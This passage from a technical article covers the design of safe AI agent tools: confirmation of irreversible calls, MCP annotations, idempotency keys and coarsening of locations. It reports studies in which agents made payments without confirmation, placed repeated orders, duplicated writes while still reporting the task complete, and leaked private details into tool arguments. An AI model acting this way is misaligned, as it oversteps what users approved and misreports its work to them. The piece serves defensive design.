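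On harder office tasks, which included new types of request and irrelevant tools, violations fell from 0.15 to 0.003 per task. The trained model still had trouble identifying the right person or event. When two contacts shared a first name, it never asked which one the user meant, and it invited the wrong person to 22 of 45 meetings. A taxi agent with two saved addresses called "office" could make the same mistake.

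Kovalenko and Redchych then tested the model on an online shop whose tools it had never seen. The shop has 547 tasks, and its irreversible calls are payments, cancellations and refunds:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Irreversible calls without confirmation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7 | 74.4% |
| Trained on the original data | 37 | 79.0% |
| Trained on data without refusal templates | 24 | 82.6% |
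| The same, with effects in the tool descriptions | 19 | 83.9% |
| The same, with near-miss requests instead | 64 | 73.9% |
| Further trained on pairs of good and bad actions | 5 | 67.1% |

Training made the model more successful in the shop but less careful. It paid without asking in 13–19 of the 28 purchase tasks. In one conversation it made a correct, confirmed purchase and then ordered the product twice more when the simulated user complained about the wording of its answer. The most careful version in the table completed fewer tasks than the untrained model.

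The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate confirming with the names of the office tools. In most versions, it never received the tools' declared effects. When the researchers added these effects to the descriptions and renamed some of the office tools during training, unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance. Three other small models also made more unconfirmed calls in the shop after training, partly because they had barely been able to use the tools before. All the models were small, and larger ones may transfer the habit better. For an agent that spends money, though, it is safer for the application to block `book_taxi` until the user approves the call.

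### MCP's effect annotations

The application has to know which calls to block. The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach four annotations to each tool:

```json
{"name": "book_taxi",
 "annotations": {"readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": true,
                 "idempotentHint": false, "openWorldHint": true}}
```

The last annotation, `openWorldHint`, means the tool interacts with outside parties, such as websites or other companies. The four values above are also the defaults, so an application should treat a tool without annotations as cautiously as one that books a taxi.

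MCP defines "destructive" more narrowly than EffectWorld does. In their March 2026 guide, MCP's maintainers treat additive changes as the opposite of destructive ones and advise developers to set `destructiveHint` to false for additive operations (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A new booking or a sent email adds something, so a developer who follows this advice could mark an irreversible tool as non-destructive.

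Annotations are called hints because nothing enforces them. During the original design discussion, one of the protocol's creators asked what an application could do with information it can't trust. The compromise was to make every annotation a hint and let each application decide how much weight to give it. A company can reasonably use hints from its own servers to decide when a prompt appears, but a guarantee requires access controls or running the tool in isolation. According to OpenAI's *Reference*, the hints affect only how ChatGPT and Codex present a call to the user.

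Many servers provide no hints. Trofimov and Novikov collected the definitions of 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers in the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026. One publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and annotated all of them, which raised the overall share of tools with at least one annotation to 74.0%. Among the rest, 47.2% had no annotations. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools from a random sample of 195 servers.

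In the larger survey, 3.1% of the tools were explicitly marked as destructive. The true share is probably higher, because the definition was narrow and annotations were missing. The survey recorded only what servers declare, and a tool without an `idempotentHint` may still handle repeated calls safely.

### When a write may already have happened

A timeout leaves it unclear whether `book_taxi` worked. The user may get two taxis if the agent books again, or none if it treats the booking as made. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents handle this in six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The study covers nine models and 25,930 runs, and nearly all the tasks included an instruction to carry out each action exactly once.

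After a lost acknowledgment, where the service completes the request but its reply never arrives, six leading models usually checked the service's records before trying again. They duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, while two weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

The leading models did much worse when the original request was still in transit. They checked for it, found nothing and repeated the call, and then the original request arrived too. This produced duplicates in 56% of runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

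Duplicates were even more common, at 74%, when the network delivered one request twice. In these cases the agent typically made one call and received a normal success message, so it had no error to react to, and better judgement after the call could not have helped. Kovalenko and Redchych nevertheless cite the figure as a rate at which agents repeat writes.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of a delayed request. In simplified form, suppose an agent always gets a taxi booked within time T of a timeout, even if the first request was lost. It must then book again before T. Now suppose the first request wasn't lost but arrives after a delay δ. If

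δ > T,

the agent has the same evidence in both cases when it decides, so it books again and two taxis come.

Waiting before checking works if the service has a short, known limit on delays. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour got 84% right.

An idempotency key avoids the wait. It is an extra argument that identifies the intended action:

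```json
{"name": "book_taxi",
 "arguments": {"pickup": "Gare de Lyon-Part-Dieu",
               "destination": "Lyon Airport",
               "idempotency_key": "c41f9e"}}
```

The service performs the action at most once for each key. If it receives `c41f9e` again, it returns the original booking. Li ran the tasks with the services' normal tools, most of which accepted no key, and then with keys available for every write that wasn't already idempotent. These are the duplicate rates for four models, one of them a weaker one:

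| What happened to the request | Normal tools | Keys available |
|---|---|---|
| Done, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| Done, but the service returned an error | 21% | 6% |
| Half of a batch done | 25% | 0% |
| Still on its way | 61% | 9% |
| Delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

Overall, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of runs without extra software. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first attempt or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". An application can prevent both mistakes by creating the key itself.

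When software silently repeated failed calls, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The two-attempt loop in the earlier `get_weather` code is harmless for a lookup, but a developer should not copy it into `book_taxi` without a key. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete, so users would rarely learn of the duplicate from the agent.

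### Who receives the coordinates

In EffectWorld's terms, `get_weather` is only a read, so it needs no confirmation. But the call still sends a location to someone else. EffectWorld's effects describe changes to data, so they don't cover this disclosure, which changes only who has the data.

For "What is the weather like where I am?", an exact position can reach all of these recipients:

| Recipient | What it receives |
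|---|---|
| Application | The position from the phone |
| Model provider | The result of `get_location`, and later the arguments of `get_weather` |
| Tool server | The arguments of `get_weather` |
| Weather service | The coordinates that the tool server forwards |
| Network equipment | The request's contents, if a company proxy decrypts them |
| Logs | A copy at any of these points |

The application normally sends the whole conversation with every request, so the model provider receives the user's coordinates repeatedly, even after the user has changed the subject. The weather service may not learn who the user is, because the request comes from the tool server, but precise coordinates taken at night can point to one house.

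A developer can keep the user's coordinates from the model provider. `get_location` could return a handle such as `place_17`, which the application could replace with the coordinates when it runs `get_weather`. The provider would then receive only the handle and the weather result, which should name the city so that the user can spot a wrong location.

A tool server may also receive a location that the model did not write. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can attach a rough location to a tool call, with a city, region, country, time zone and coordinates. It can also attach anonymized identifiers for the user and the conversation. These help a server limit excessive use, but they also let it link one person's calls over time. Several rough locations could then show which part of a city someone lives in and where they work.

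The Model Context Protocol (MCP) can also expose a location through web request headers. If a server developer marks a parameter with `x-mcp-header`, the application copies its value into a header, which lets network equipment direct the request to the right region without reading its body. The protocol warns developers not to mark passwords, access tokens or personal data, because that equipment can read the headers. It forbids the marker on parameters of type `number`, which protects most latitudes and longitudes, but allows it on strings, so a `location` field containing a home address could still end up in a header.

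### How coarse a location can be

A weather lookup rarely needs an exact position. One degree of latitude is about 111 km everywhere, while a degree of longitude shrinks with the cosine of the latitude φ:

east–west distance ≈ 111 km × cos φ.

At Lyon's latitude of 45.76°, this is about 78 km. Rounding both coordinates therefore places the user somewhere in a rectangle of the following size:

| Decimal places | North–south | East–west in Lyon | Area |
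|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 m | 8 m | 86 m² |
| 3 | 111 m | 78 m | 0.0086 km² |
| 2 | 1.1 km | 0.78 km | 0.86 km² |
| 1 | 11 km | 7.8 km | 86 km² |

Rounding coordinates to two decimals moves the point by at most 0.7 km, which is close enough for nearly any forecast. But the rectangle containing all the points that round to the same values is smaller than the 3 km² of Android's approximate location, and in the countryside it may contain only one farm. Rounding to one decimal hides the location far better but can move the point by almost 7 km, which is usually acceptable on flat land but less so in mountains or on a coast.

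The rounding should happen inside `get_location`, before the model or any outside service receives the result. If `get_weather` does it instead, the model provider already has the exact position.

A taxi booking needs the exact pickup point, but a weather lookup can use a rounded position, so one setting can't suit both tools. Permission to read a phone's position also doesn't determine where the application may send it. The application could use the rounded position for weather by default and, when the user wants a taxi, ask, "Share your exact location with the taxi company for this booking?" The answer would apply only to that booking.

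### Do agents share more than they need to?

Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, gave three models 20 everyday requests that contained personal information. One user asked about the weather near a cardiology appointment. The model put the full street address in the `location` field and added "cardiology appointment at 2pm" as context, although the weather service needed only "Cleveland, OH". These are the shares of calls that contained unnecessary private data:

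| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for privacy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |

Rates in ordinary use would be lower, since every request in the test included something private. The models are also old, and newer ones may follow the privacy prompt better. But the test shows that a prompt is weak protection, since more than a third of calls still included unneeded data even in the best result.

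Li and Xu instead put software between the agent and the tool to rewrite the arguments. It scores each call by adding up

sensitivity × exposure × necessity

for every private item it finds. Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4, and exposure from 0.2 for a tool on the user's device to 1 for an outside company without a data agreement. The last factor is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does. A weather call with the name and address of a cancer hospital scores 4 for the name, 3 for the street and 3 for the postcode, or 10 in total. Replacing all of it with "New York, NY" reduces the score to 0.

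On 307 calls written by the models, the software lowered the total score by 81–92%. This overstates the protection, because the score excludes items the software misses, and the software detected only about 70% of locations. In a separate test, the rewritten calls gave equivalent results in 16 of 20 tasks. All four failures involved maps, where the software had removed an address that the tool needed. Removing an address would probably harm a taxi booking too.

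A weather tool can avoid most of this by accepting only a city or a pair of rounded coordinates as the location and having no free-text field for context. The model then has no obvious place to put the appointment. OpenAI similarly bars developers of ChatGPT apps from requesting GPS coordinates or addresses, and says they should rely on the rough location ChatGPT supplies.

### What assistants do with a location

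ChatGPT gained device location sharing in March 2026. The setting is optional and off by default, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Enables Location Sharing For More Localized Near Me Results* (2026). On phones, users can share their approximate location without sharing their precise one. PPC Land's *ChatGPT quietly rolled out location sharing* reports that OpenAI deletes the precise location after using it for a response.

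Deleting the coordinates doesn't remove everything they revealed. If ChatGPT recommends three cafés near the user, their names stay in the chat history until the user deletes it, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. With device sharing off, ChatGPT may still infer an approximate position from the user's IP address.

Duck.ai, which passes questions on to other companies' models, shares less by default. DuckDuckGo gives the model provider the date, the user's time zone and their preferred units, but not their IP address. Users can choose to add their city. This default is sensible for weather questions, since an assistant without a city can ask for one.

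Google's general location policy covers Timeline, an optional setting that makes a user's devices regularly save precise positions, even when no Google app is open. The user can view and delete this history. It reveals far more than the single position used for a weather lookup, so an agent should not have access to it merely because the user asked for a forecast.

The design of the permission screen may also affect what people share. *Approximate vs Precise* (2026) describes how Android shows the approximate and precise options side by side, while iOS puts the choice in a corner toggle.

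### Confirmation and the habit of approving

Confirmation prompts are the most common use of MCP's annotations, but they work only if the user reads them. If a user reads a fraction r of the prompts and notices a fraction d of the wrong addresses in them, the prompts prevent r × d of these errors. With invented values of r = 0.9 and d = 0.8, they prevent 72%. If constant prompting reduces r to 0.2, they prevent 16%.

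None of these studies measured r with real people, but two of them used simulated users who behaved very differently. The simulated user in EffectWorld confirms every proposal. In one task, a trained model noticed that the person it was meant to reply to had never written, and proposed a reply to someone else. The user agreed and the model sent the email, so the confirmation prompt added a step without preventing the mistake.

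In Li's test, the agent could hand a problem to a simulated operator who checked what had happened. When the agents couldn't check a write themselves, the leading models handed the problem over in 87% of runs with a fault, and 13% of runs ended in a duplicate. Duplicates were more common, at 28–31%, for non-idempotent writes that the agents could check, because the agents relied on records that didn't yet show the delayed request. A person who investigates is therefore much more useful than one who only approves the action.

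The Model Context Protocol's cautious defaults can produce many confirmation prompts. In Trofimov and Novikov's survey, tools without annotations outnumber those marked destructive by about 15 to one, excluding the dominant publisher's tools. An application that asked before every call to an unannotated tool would often interrupt users for harmless lookups. The protocol's maintainers report that many developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer to run tools in isolation. Isolation can protect files on a computer, but it can't undo actions that take effect elsewhere, such as ordering a taxi or sending a message.

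Tool design can reduce how often an agent must ask the user for permission. Trofimov and Novikov suggest a quote, which gives the price without booking anything, or a hold that expires if nobody confirms it. A taxi agent could get quotes without asking, then ask once at the end. For lookups that send only a rounded location, one permission in the settings is enough.

A prompt to confirm a taxi booking should show the pickup address and the price. A map would help a user notice that the pin is on the hotel. If the prompt is also meant to protect a location, the application must hold back the arguments until the user agrees. ChatGPT does this for the visual components that a tool displays.

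Each approval should cover one action with fixed arguments. The application can create an idempotency key when the user approves a taxi booking and reuse it for any retry. If the model changes the pickup point or requests another taxi, the application asks the user again and creates a new key.
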